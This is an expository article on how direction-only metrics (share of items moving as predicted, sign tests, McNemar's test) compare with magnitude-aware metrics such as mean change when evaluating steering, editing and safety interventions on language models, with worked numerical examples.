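# Direction-only and magnitude-aware metrics in steering and intervention studies

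## What is measured on each item

Direction-only and magnitude-aware metrics summarize experiments in which researchers change something about a language model and measure the effect on its answers. They give the model the same prompts with and without the change, so each prompt yields a pair of results. A direction-only metric keeps the sign of the difference within each pair and discards its size. The most common one is the fraction of prompts whose results changed in the predicted direction. A magnitude-aware metric, such as the average difference, depends on the size of the changes. The two metrics can show effects in opposite directions on the same data, and readers usually cannot tell whether they do if a paper reports only one.

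Researchers run these experiments to learn which parts of a model produce a behaviour and to look for ways to make models more honest or less dangerous. Here, an *item* is one prompt, question or scenario that the model receives both with and without the intervention.

### The interventions

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces the next word. Steering changes those numbers while the model runs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a popular method called contrastive activation addition. They took 250 questions about a behaviour, each with one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not, and recorded the activations with each answer in place. They averaged the differences to get the steering vector.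 They then multiplied this vector by a number, the steering strength, and added it to the activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat while the model answered new questions. They mostly used a strength of 1. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, where a negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

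Other experiments alter the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and keeps from one prompt to the next. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, rewrote a single matrix in a middle layer so that the model would, for instance, place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Fine-tuning changes many weights by training the model further on new examples. Researchers can also train a second model in the same way but leave out one component, such as a dataset, and compare the two. Because these are separate models, rather than one model before and after a change, their results can be paired only by question. Some answers would also change if the second training run differed only in its random seed. Studies of this kind often compare several versions at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*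 (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired comparison to these studies by fitting one statistical model with a term for each version and a term for each question.

A safety measure can be a steering vector, a round of fine-tuning, or something outside the model, such as an instruction at the top of the conversation or a filter that blocks certain requests. Some designs combine these. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a procedure for scenarios in which a small model must choose between STOP and KEEP. The procedure uses a classifier's estimate of whether the prompt concerns a shutdown to help decide whether to steer the model towards STOP. It chooses among five steering strengths, from 0.01 to 0.20, and checks the resulting probabilities before accepting one. A measure that acts only on some prompts leaves the others unchanged,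 so its results will contain many *ties*, items whose measured outcome did not change.

### Running the same item twice

The idea of an effect on one item comes from the statistics of experiments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment *t* on a unit *u*, relative to a control *c*, as the difference between two outcomes:

effect on *u* = Yₜ(*u*) − Y꜀(*u*)

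Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. A child who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, for example, cannot also spend it on the old one. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers usually get around it by assigning many units to the two conditions at random and estimating the average effect instead of the effect on each unit.

Some units are easier to measure under both conditions than children are. Holland's example is a light switch. After flicking it, most people believe they know what the room looks like with the light on and with it off. They are assuming that the response does not depend on when they try the switch (temporal stability) and that the first trial does not affect the second (causal transience). A model with fixed weights satisfies both assumptions almost by construction. Once the steering vector is removed and a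 new conversation begins, nothing of the earlier run remains. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) relies on the same property when it uses language models to simulate data in which both potential outcomes are visible.

Patients are more like the children, because they take one treatment at a time, the first may linger in the body, and the illness changes in the meantime. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) explain in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* that measuring a patient once on each treatment cannot separate that patient's own response from ordinary fluctuation, and that people who seem to respond in a first crossover often do not respond in a second. Estimating one person's effect requires switching between the treatments repeatedly, which suits treatments that start and wash out fast.

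The model's advantage depends on the researchers starting each run fresh. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models to divide priority for a medical resource between two patients, then asked again with one added sentence about the patients' social background. In one version the model could see its first answer, and in the other it could not. The average shift differed detectably between the two versions in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and background attribute. The paper calls the version with the earlier answer in view "paired-inference", but the paired design described here needs the other version. The model may also change between runs if researchers reach it only through a company's servers, because the company may update it. And if the model writes its answer by sampling words at random, one run per condition is a single draw, so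 the same prompt can score differently on two runs even without an intervention.

Pairing also makes the average difference between conditions more precise, because some prompts score high and others low regardless of the intervention. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3 in each condition and correlate at 0.9 when the prompts are the same. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18 with different prompts and 18 − 2 × 0.9 × 9 = 1.8 with the same prompts, so pairing gives the same precision with a tenth as many prompts. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free", and Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

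### Outcomes and the item-level change

Much of the steering literature uses the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word (strictly a token, a word or piece of one) before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the target answer's logit minus the alternative's: positive when the model favours the target, negative when it favours the alternative. If *d* is the logit difference and only those two answers count, the probability of the target is

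p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The conversion from logit difference to two-way probability always preserves order, as Tan and colleagues note, so the fraction of rising items is the same on both scales. Average changes can differ between the scales, because the effect of a given gain in logit difference on probability depends on where the item starts. A gain of 2 takes an undecided item from 50% to 88%, but it takes an item at −5 from 0.7% to only 4.7%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference partly for this reason, since model components add to it more or less linearly, while probability exaggerates changes near the middle of the scale.

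They also point out a weakness of the logit difference, which is that it can rise either because the target gained or because the alternative lost. An intervention that only damages the model will push its answers towards randomness, which looks like progress on items where the alternative was ahead. The shutdown study guards against this by tracking how much probability stays on the two valid answers, in case steering has moved it to unrelated words.

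Researchers can read probabilities off the model's output scores or ask the model to state them, as Gibson and colleagues did when they had each model fill in a number for each patient.

When the outcome is free text, researchers usually have another model grade it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) assigns a separate blinded judge to each behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports scores for how well the text expresses the intended concept, its coherence, and its relevance to the prompt. An item can then have several changes with different signs, because a heavily steered answer may express the concept better but be less coherent. The simplest outcome is binary, such as whether the model refused or whether it got a sum right. This is often the outcome people care about most, but each item's change can only be −1, 0 or +1, and may be 0 for most items.

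Whatever the outcome *y*, the *item-level change* is

Δᵢ = yᵢ(with the intervention) − yᵢ(without it)

with the sign reversed if the prediction was a decrease, so that a positive Δᵢ always means "as predicted". The *direction share* is the fraction of items with Δᵢ above zero. An item with Δᵢ below zero is a *reversed* item; steering papers say "anti-steerable". Braun and colleagues compute the change in exactly this way from the logit difference. Tan and colleagues instead fit a line through the logit differences at all seven strengths and take its slope, so an item that they count as reversed has a downward trend across the whole range, and may still have gained at one particular strength.

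### Moved, flipped, or ended on the desired side

Papers use "success" for at least three different counts. An item *moved* if its change is positive. It *flipped* if the change was large enough to alter the model's answer or its classification. It *ended on the desired side* if the target is ahead after the intervention, wherever the item began. Four invented items, measured in logit difference, show how these counts can differ.

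| Without | With | Change | Moved as predicted | Flipped to the target | Ended on the desired side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | yes | no | no |
| −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| +3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | no | no | yes |
| +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | no | no (flipped away) | no |

The first two items changed by the same amount, but only one flipped, because it started near zero. Half of the items ended on the desired side, but that alone isn't evidence of an effect, because half of them started there.

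All three counts appear in the literature. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with two competing answers and amplified the internal representation of the one the model had not chosen. They write in the introduction that the final answer "can be effectively steered", with success rates of 66.7% to 85.4%. An intervention counts as successful when the logit difference, averaged over five random seeds, shifts in the expected direction by any amount, so these rates don't measure how many answers flipped, which the paper reports separately.

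*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) clearly shows how far a change in logit difference can diverge from a change in answers. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which it has to work out which of two people received a gift, and replaced one direction in its activations with the value from a sentence with the names in the other order. One such replacement cut the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed only 4.2% of the answers. The mean logit difference was about 3.5 to begin with, or odds of 33 to 1, so roughly halving it usually leaves the same name in front. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure here because three components of that strength together would change the answer, which seems fair if the aim is to find contributing parts. The paper goes on to argue that this particular replacement works through a pathway that is normally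 inactive, which is not evident from either number.

Whether a change counts as a flip depends on the chosen threshold. Gibson and colleagues count a flip when the second patient's probability rises from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. They planned their sample around the average shift rather than the flip rate because, in pilot runs of the settings that moved most, 20 runs were enough to estimate the shift to within about 0.014. A flip rate near one half, estimated from the same 20 runs, would be uncertain by more than ±0.2. The shutdown study uses a stricter criterion, which requires the preferred answer to change from KEEP to STOP and a measure of the probability on KEEP to fall.

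Model editing studies routinely count how many items have the intended outcome after the edit. The "efficacy score" of Meng and colleagues is the share of cases in which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new, false fact than to the true one. GPT-2 XL already scores 22.2% before any editing.

Another variant requires a minimum shift. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts "direction" and "effectiveness" separately, and effectiveness requires the logit difference to shift by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. The effectiveness count was 85.3% of the direction count for the paper's own method and 75.6% for the comparison method. The paper describes 0.2 as a rule of thumb and notes that a smaller shift would be enough to change the output for some prompts.

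### Ten prompts

Suppose a steering vector produces the following changes in logit difference on ten prompts:

+0.1, +0.2, +0.3, +0.4, +0.5, +0.6, +0.7, +0.8, −3.0, −4.0

Eight of the ten changes are positive, so the direction share is 80%. The middle two changes are +0.3 and +0.4, so the median is +0.35. The gains add up to 3.6 and the losses to 7.0, which gives a total of −3.4 and a mean of −0.34.

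All three figures are correct. Anyone who picks one of these prompts blindly and bets that steering raised it will win four times in five. The typical prompt gained about a third of a logit. And the losses on two prompts outweigh the gains on the other eight, so that added together the prompts ended up further from the target than they began. The share and the median are blind to how bad the losses are. If the last change were −40 instead of −4, neither would budge, while the mean would drop to −3.94. Without the two reversed prompts the mean would be +0.45. (Ten prompts say little about prompts in general, whichever test or standardized effect size one computes from them.)

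The number of flips cannot be calculated from the ten changes alone, because it also depends on where each prompt started. If the eight rising prompts all began at −1 and the two falling ones at +2, no answer flips to the target and two flip away from it. The 80% direction share is then misleading, because the intervention changed answers only for the worse. If the eight began at −0.05 and the other two at −2, eight answers flip to the target and none flips away, and the mean of −0.34 is misleading instead.

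## What the share of items moving as predicted can and cannot show

### Mean and spread

A direction share of 80% can occur with a negative mean, as in the ten-prompt example, only if the changes are distributed asymmetrically. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the direction share depends only on their mean μ and standard deviation σ.

direction share = Φ(μ / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A change is negative only if it falls more than μ, or μ/σ standard deviations, below the mean, so the proportion of changes that aren't negative is Φ(μ/σ).

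| Mean ÷ standard deviation | Direction share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

Psychologists use this formula to turn a mean and a standard deviation into a percentage that lay readers can follow. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, applies it to invented ratings of two films by ten people. The first film scores 1.00 point higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.67. The ratio is 1.5, from which Lakens calculates a 93% chance that someone who watches both films will prefer the first. In the ratings, though, eight people preferred the first film and two rated the films equally, so the share is 80%, or 100% if ties are excluded. The formula assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which doesn't allow for ties, but ties are common when people rate in whole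 points.

The formula is less accurate for skewed data. For the ten prompts, which had a mean change of −0.34 and a standard deviation of 1.70, it predicts a direction share of 42%. The formula helps explain what drives the share and gives a rough estimate when a paper reports only a mean and a standard deviation. When the item-level changes are available, it is better to count the items that moved as predicted.

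In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) isolated the role of spread by constructing four sets of 50 test-score improvements, each with a mean of 57.4 points. They generated the first set at random, then made each of the other three by subtracting 20, 40 or 60 points from ten of the improvements and adding the same amount to ten others.

| Standard deviation | People who improved | Share predicted by the formula |
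|---|---|---|
| 26.4 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 98.5% |
| 30.1 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 97.2% |
| 37.9 | 47 of 50 (94%) | 93.5% |
| 48.0 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 88.4% |

A t-test, the standard test of whether a mean differs from zero, gives p < 0.001 for all four sets. Speelman and McGann suspect that many researchers would therefore draw much the same conclusion from each, although six people in the last set got worse. The count reflects those six cases, but it doesn't reflect the difference in spread between the first two sets, because the extra spread doesn't push anyone below zero.

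The mean and the standard deviation have the same units, so their ratio has no units, and neither does the share. If doubling the steering strength doubled the change on every item, the mean and the standard deviation would both double and the share would stay the same. The share measures how consistent the effect is across items. Models may not respond that evenly, but over any range where they roughly do, the share doesn't indicate how strong the steering was.

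### A hundred prompts and a tenth of a point

If a model gives the target answer with a probability of 30.0% on each of 100 prompts, and an intervention raises every probability to 30.1%, the direction share is 100%. The effect is only 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.005 in logit difference. With one answer sampled per prompt, the intervention would add an average of one target answer per thousand prompts. An intervention that raised the probability from 30% to 90% on all 100 prompts would have the same direction share.

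This is an extreme case, but milder versions arise easily from the way researchers measure language models. Adding almost any vector to the activations changes the output scores at least slightly, so logit differences rarely tie, and a change of 0.005 counts the same as a change of 5. Experiments on people have a weaker form of the problem. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, warn that on a slider with many points, participants can record a tiny difference in the wrong direction when they meant a small one in the right direction.

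A sign test would make the result look even stronger, since 100 rises out of 100 are practically impossible if rises and falls are equally likely. The test would show that the intervention has an effect, but not whether the effect matters, which is usually what a decision depends on. *Parametric versus non-parametric statistics in the analysis of randomized trials* favors methods that estimate a difference because clinicians and patients want to know how much a treatment helps as well as whether it does.

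### Reversals, ties and ceilings

A high direction share puts no limit on the damage done by the reversed items. Suppose there are no ties, a share *s* of the items gain *g* on average, and the rest lose *l* on average. Then

mean change = s × g − (1 − s) × l

and the mean is negative whenever *l*/*g* exceeds *s*/(1 − *s*). At a share of 80%, the average loss has to be more than four times the average gain. At 90% it has to be more than nine times, and at 99% more than ninety-nine times. In the ten-prompt example the average loss was 3.5 and the average gain 0.45, a ratio of nearly eight. Ninety-nine to one sounds safe until one considers what the items might be. If 99 answers become slightly more polite and one now contains working instructions for a weapon, few people would call the intervention an improvement.

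Researchers disagree about how to count ties, the items that don't change. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, defines a related statistic for two separate groups as wins divided by wins plus losses, which leaves ties out of the denominator. The direction share defined here includes them. The choice hardly matters for logit differences, but it matters a great deal for a safety measure that acts on few prompts. If a filter improves 18 answers out of 1,000, worsens 2 and leaves 980 unchanged, it moved 90% of affected items in the predicted direction, but only 1.8% of all items. A reader needs all three counts to calculate both percentages.

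The number of ties also depends on how finely answers are scored. A judge model that uses a scale from 1 to 5 will give many items the same score with and without the intervention, where a finer scale would have shown a difference.

Items that start at the top of the scale cannot rise. Suppose a safety intervention turns three quarters of a model's harmful answers into refusals and changes nothing else. If the model already refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, 15 items improve and the direction share is 15%. On a harder set of 100, where the model starts out refusing only 20, the share is 60%, even though the intervention works equally well on both sets. Dividing by the number of items with room to improve gives 75% in both cases, but this leaves out the items at the ceiling, which can only stay the same or get worse. A separate count is needed to show how many of those items fell.

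Rating scales also have ceilings. McManus and colleagues point out that a participant who gives one scenario the top mark cannot rate the next one higher, and so records an unintended tie. To test whether this explained why so few of their participants fitted the predicted pattern, they let some people see all the scenarios before rating any. The proportion who fitted it fell from 24% to 19%, so the ceiling did not account for their result.

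### Comparing two interventions

Papers often use direction shares to rank methods, and differences in spread are most misleading in these rankings. In the invented example below, changes in logit difference are normally distributed.

| | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Items that rise at all | 98% | 84% |
| Items that rise by more than 1 | 2% | 69% |
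| Items that fall by more than 1 | almost none | 7% |

A moves a larger share of items in the predicted direction, but B's average effect is four times as large. If it takes a change of about 1 to alter an answer, A alters almost none of the answers and B alters most of them. B also pushes one item in fifteen far in the wrong direction, so someone who cannot tolerate reversals might still choose A.

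More varied prompts will also often produce more varied effects, and so a lower share for the same mean. Measurement noise widens the spread of effects too, and can make items look reversed when they are not. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, advise researchers to think about an average effect by first considering the distribution of individual effects. For example, an average gain of 0.4 might come from a gain of 0.4 on every prompt, for a direction share of 100%, or from a gain of 2 on a fifth of the prompts and nothing on the others, for a share of 20%.

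Speelman and McGann's remedy is to plot the share of people who improved by at least 10%, at least 20%, and so on, as well as the share who improved at all. They reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people, 20 in each of five conditions, learned to tell dangerous skin lesions from harmless ones. In each of the two conditions that included practice on pictures of lesions, at least 80% of people cut their decision time by 30% or more. The original paper had reported accuracy improvements of 12 to 15%, but the largest improvement that 80% of the people who practised had reached was 2.5 percentage points.

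They call this kind of analysis a superior measure of effect size. That seems right for the whole curve, which contains the sizes, but not for the single point at zero, which is all that a direction share reports. They also suggest that requiring an effect to appear in 80% of people would stop researchers from chasing small effects. It would not do so with the threshold at zero, because the 100 prompts that rose by a tenth of a point would pass.

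### The case for counting directions

Because the direction share ignores the size of each change, any rescaling that preserves the order of scores leaves it unchanged. It is the same for logit differences as for probabilities, for example. Such a rescaling can change the mean and even reverse its sign. The rescaling can also differ from item to item. If a judge model is stricter on some questions than on others, or each question has its own marking scheme, the changes may not be comparable across questions, which makes averaging them dubious. Counting how many scores went up is still legitimate, provided that each question's scale stayed the same between the two runs.

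Medical statisticians count winners for a similar reason. Many trials measure outcomes as ordered grades, such as the New York Heart Association's classes of heart failure, where nobody can say whether the step from class I to II equals the step from III to IV. Wang and Pocock (2013), in *A win ratio approach to comparing ordinal or non-normal outcomes*, pair every patient on the new treatment with every patient on the control, then divide the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better by the number in which the control patient did. They propose this win ratio as an interpretable estimate of the effect, because the usual rank test gives only a p-value. Ratings of an answer's "coherence" from 1 to 5 are also ordered grades, and the steps between them may not be equal.

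Counts are also less sensitive to outliers than averages are. In one of the skin-lesion conditions without practice, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on average, but one participant, who went from 20% to 97%, accounted for more than half of the total gain. Without that person, the average gain falls to 3.2 points, while the share who improved barely changes, from 13 of 20 to 12 of 19.

Many theories predict only the sign of an effect. A researcher who believes that a direction in a model's activations represents honesty will predict that adding it makes answers more honest, but will seldom have grounds to predict by how much. The share of items that moved as predicted is a direct test of such a theory. *Persons as Effect Sizes* (Grice et al., 2020) makes this argument for psychology. It recommends reporting the percentage of participants who behaved as the theory predicted, and its example of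 a useful report also includes a conventional effect size.

McManus and colleagues asked what readers think a sentence about an average means. They showed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers a write-up of a moral psychology experiment that ended with a claim about what "people" judged, and asked what percentage of the participants the claim was meant to cover. Depending on the version, 81% or 88% of the laypeople and 73% or 80% of the researchers named a figure above half. The team then checked the data behind claims in ten published papers and found that the claims fitted between 3% and 50% of participants.

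McManus and colleagues looked for bad cases, as they acknowledge, so their percentages don't show how common the problem is. Each claim also combined several comparisons, and a participant had to match all of them. In one of their own studies, 51% of participants showed one of the two predicted differences, 55% showed the other, and about 30% showed both. If the two differences were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.51 × 0.55), so the 30% figure is low mostly because it combines two small majorities. A direction share for a single prediction is a much easier test to pass. Still, the survey result probably carries over to machine learning. A reader told that a steering vector "makes the model more truthful" will likely assume that it does so on most prompts, and a mean alone doesn't establish that.

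A reviewer of Speelman and McGann's paper objected that standard effect sizes already show how far two groups overlap. They replied that overlap between groups does not show whether each individual went up or down. McManus and colleagues acknowledge that their own counts ignore magnitude and treat each recorded direction as free of error, which is a strong assumption when each person answers once per condition.

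The strongest practical reason to count directions may be that the count shows how many items the intervention made worse. *What's the Harm?* (2022) argues that a change with an average effect of zero can't be called harmless, since it may hurt a sizeable group while helping another. In medicine and social policy, the size of that group is very hard to determine because of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose half the patients recover in each arm of a trial. The treatment may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have cured half of them and prevented the other half from recovering. The fraction harmed could be anything from zero to one half, and a larger trial of the same design would not narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* derives the tightest bounds that background information about the patients allows. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that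 averaging within subgroups doesn't solve the problem either, because a subgroup's average only compares mean outcomes under the two treatments and doesn't identify which individuals got worse.

Experiments on language models mostly avoid this difficulty. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both with and without an intervention, the researcher can check whether they are the same 50. Reporting only the difference between the two averages discards this information, since an unpaired experiment could have estimated that difference. Researchers should report the number of reversed items directly, because subtracting the direction share from 100% gives a figure that also includes ties.

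### Vote counting in research reviews

Medical researchers have argued for decades about vote counting, which is similar to the direction share. When they review the literature on a treatment, they sometimes count how many studies favoured it, much as the direction share counts items that moved as predicted. Cochrane, best known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, gives rules for vote counting in a handbook chapter by McKenzie and Brennan (2024), *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*.

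They rank meta-analysis first, which pools the effect sizes from each study, weighted by precision, to estimate the average effect. Vote counting by direction is "acceptable" when studies report only a direction or report results too inconsistently to combine. It can show whether there is any evidence of an effect. They note that it provides no information on magnitude, ignores differences in study size, and detects effects less reliably than methods that combine p-values.

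McKenzie and Brennan's worked example uses invented data from 15 trials of midwife-led maternity care. Three trials don't give a direction. Of the other 12, ten (83%) favour midwife-led care, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%. This count gives a trial with 65 women the same weight as one with nearly 2,000, and an odds ratio of 1.1 (barely any difference in satisfaction) the same weight as one of 2.3. In another scenario, where all 15 effect sizes are available, the median odds ratio is 1.32, a modest benefit whose size can't be worked out from the count.

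Vote counting in meta-analysis ignores both study size and effect size. Differences in study size have no close counterpart among prompts that a model answers once each under the same conditions, but the share of prompts that move as predicted also omits effect size. Cochrane accepts vote counting when the original papers do not report usable effect sizes, a condition that most steering studies do not meet. An experimenter who has computed a logit difference for every prompt already has the effect sizes, and has no comparable reason to publish the count without them.

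McKenzie and Brennan reject two other kinds of vote counting. One counts only statistically significant results as votes in favour. A small study may find the same effect as a large one but miss significance, so the two would be counted differently, and in many situations adding more studies makes the method less likely to detect a real effect. The other uses ad hoc rules that mix direction, significance and size, such as counting any improvement above 10% as a benefit when a study reports no significance test. Haddaway and Watson (2016), in *On the benefits of systematic reviews for wildlife parasitology*, go further and want reviewers to avoid vote counting altogether. They define it as sorting studies into positive, negative and non-significant, the version Cochrane also rejects, but their complaint that it ignores magnitude and variability also applies to counting directions.

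The objection to home-made rules also applies to a common suggestion for improving the direction share, which is to count an item only if it moved by some minimum amount. McManus and colleagues recommend such a minimum as an option, and one of the steering papers described earlier uses 0.2 in logit difference. A cutoff that the researchers fixed in advance and justified is better than one they picked after seeing the results, but another team will still choose a different one. Speelman and McGann's curve avoids the problem by showing the share at every cutoff.

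Cochrane's guidance also leaves open how to treat studies whose results point in different directions. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) applied the guidance to a review of whether warmer, more energy-efficient housing improves health. Most studies measured several outcomes, such as coughing and wheezing, so the paper gave a study a direction only if at least 70% of its related outcomes agreed, and otherwise labelled it conflicting or unclear. For general health, five studies were positive, one negative and one conflicting. For respiratory health, five were positive, one negative and four conflicting. A sign test cannot use the conflicting studies, so it gives the same p-value, 0.22, for both outcomes, even though the evidence on respiratory health is more mixed.

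They then imagine a review of 20 studies in which 8 are positive, 1 is negative and 11 are conflicting. The sign test would use only the 9 studies with a clear direction and, they write, would "arguably misrepresent the synthesis", because 89% of those 9 are positive but only 40% of all 20 are. They propose a chart with an arrow for every study, including a sideways arrow for the conflicting ones.

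## Sign tests and paired rank tests

When eight of ten prompts rise, chance is a possible explanation. Suppose the intervention has no consistent effect, so that each prompt is as likely to rise as to fall. The number of rises then behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly *k* heads in *n* tosses is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tosses come up heads. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Of these, 45 have eight heads, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the chance of eight or more is 56 in 1,024. Two or fewer heads would be just as surprising, which doubles the figure and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.109. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the ten prompts are not evidence that rises are more common than falls.

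This calculation is the sign test, one of the oldest tests in statistics. John Arbuthnot applied it in 1710 to London's birth records, in which boys had outnumbered girls in each of 82 years. Reviewers who count votes by direction apply the same test to studies instead of prompts.

The p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as on the share that rose.

| Prompts that rose | Direction share | Two-sided p-value |
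|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.109 |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.012 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.000000001 |
| 5,100 of 10,000 | 51% | 0.047 |

A confidence interval for the share distinguishes the two. For 8 of 10, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%, and for 80 of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. The 51% result also passes the usual significance cutoff, but the intervention is hardly consistent, since it moves 49% of prompts the other way.

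### The null hypothesis and the cost of discarding sizes

The null hypothesis of the sign test is that positive and negative changes are equally likely. If there are no ties, this is the same as a median change of zero, but it implies nothing about the mean. *Stat 5102 Notes* (Geyer, 2003), a university handout, pairs each test with a corresponding interval and estimate, which for the sign test is the median. To find the interval, one sorts the changes and counts in equally far from both ends. On the ten prompts, the second-smallest and second-largest changes give an interval for the median from −3.0 to +0.7 with 97.9% confidence, and the third-smallest and third-largest give +0.1 to +0.6 with 89.1% confidence. No interval of this kind has exactly 95% confidence, because the binomial distribution is discrete.

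The sign test assumes only that the prompts are independent, so the changes can have any distribution. If the changes are normally distributed, though, discarding their sizes loses information. When the mean μ is small compared with the standard deviation σ, the direction share Φ(μ/σ) is about 0.5 + 0.4μ/σ. Its standard error over *n* prompts is about 0.5/√*n*, so the share lies about 0.8 × √*n* × μ/σ standard errors from one half, while the mean lies √*n* × μ/σ standard errors from zero. The sign test's signal is therefore about 0.8 times as strong as the t-test's. Because the signal grows with the square root of the sample size, the sign test's relative efficiency is about 0.8 squared, or 0.64 (exactly, 2/π). A sign test on 100 prompts detects a small average effect about as well as a t-test on 64.

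The sign test can need fewer prompts than the t-test when the data have long tails. If the changes follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve, the sign test needs only half as many.

### Two ways to treat ties

Most textbooks and software packages delete ties before running the sign test. Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, argue that this is usually a mistake. Their example study measured the heart rate of 20 patients before and after a dose of the drug dichloroacetate. Heart rate rose in 15 patients, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 2. They compare deleting the ties with counting them as failures, and then imagine the same study with other numbers of unchanged patients.

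| Patients with no change | One-sided p, ties deleted | One-sided p, ties counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 (the actual study) | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 0.57 |

Deleting ties tests the null hypothesis that rises are no more common than falls, while counting ties as failures tests the null that no more than half of all patients show a rise, which amounts to testing whether the median change is above zero. Dey and colleagues recommend counting ties when the researcher wants to know about the typical response, and deleting them when the question is which kind of change is more common. They think the typical response is what matters in most applications.

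Counting ties as failures is less convincing for a safety measure that acts on few prompts. The filter from the previous section improved 18 answers, worsened 2 and left 980 unchanged. The two-sided p-value is 0.0004 if the ties are deleted. If they count as failures, even a perfect filter could not pass the test, because most prompts don't trigger it. Deleting the ties seems right here, provided the paper also reports that there were 980.

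Dey and colleagues describe a similar exception in a trial of the AIDS drug AZT. Some patients had no detectable viral antigen in their blood before treatment, so their levels could only stay the same or go up. A zero difference in one of these patients means something different from a zero difference in a patient whose level could have fallen. The same holds for a harmful request that the model already refused before the intervention.

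### Yes/no outcomes

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 prompts draw a harmful answer without a safety intervention. With the intervention, 28 of those 40 no longer do, but 4 other prompts now do.

| | Harmless with | Harmful with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Harmless without | 956 | 4 | 960 |
| Total | 984 | 16 | 1,000 |

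The 12 prompts that stayed harmful count equally in the rates before and after, so they cancel in the difference. The harmful rate falls by (28 − 4)/1,000, and it would stay the same only if fixes and new failures were equal in number. McNemar's null hypothesis of equal rates therefore means that a changed prompt is as likely to get worse as to get better. The exact version of the test, described in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), compares the split among the changed prompts with a binomial distribution with probability one half, which makes it the sign test with ties deleted. For 28 fixes among 32 changed prompts, the two-sided p-value is about 0.00002.

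A paper could accurately describe this result in several ways. Among the prompts that changed, 87.5% improved, and 70% of the initially harmful prompts improved. Only 3.2% of all prompts changed, and the direction share, which counts every item, is 2.8%. The harmful rate fell from 4.0% to 1.6%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.5. The p-value supports the claim that the drop is real but does not measure its size. If the same 28 fixes and 4 new failures had occurred among 100,000 prompts, the p-value would be identical, but the rate would have fallen by only 0.024 percentage points.

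Some recent machine learning papers report both the test result and the size of the difference. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example of 20 problems, in which a new method gets 8 right that the old one got wrong and 1 wrong that the old one got right. The p-value for 8 of the 9 changed problems favoring the new method is 0.039, and the paper also gives the difference in accuracy, which is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. *FutureBench* (2026) tests whether models adopt a false answer and whether prompt wording affects how often they do. It runs McNemar's exact test on the questions whose outcome changed between two prompts, and also reports the difference in rates over all 902 questions with a bootstrap interval.

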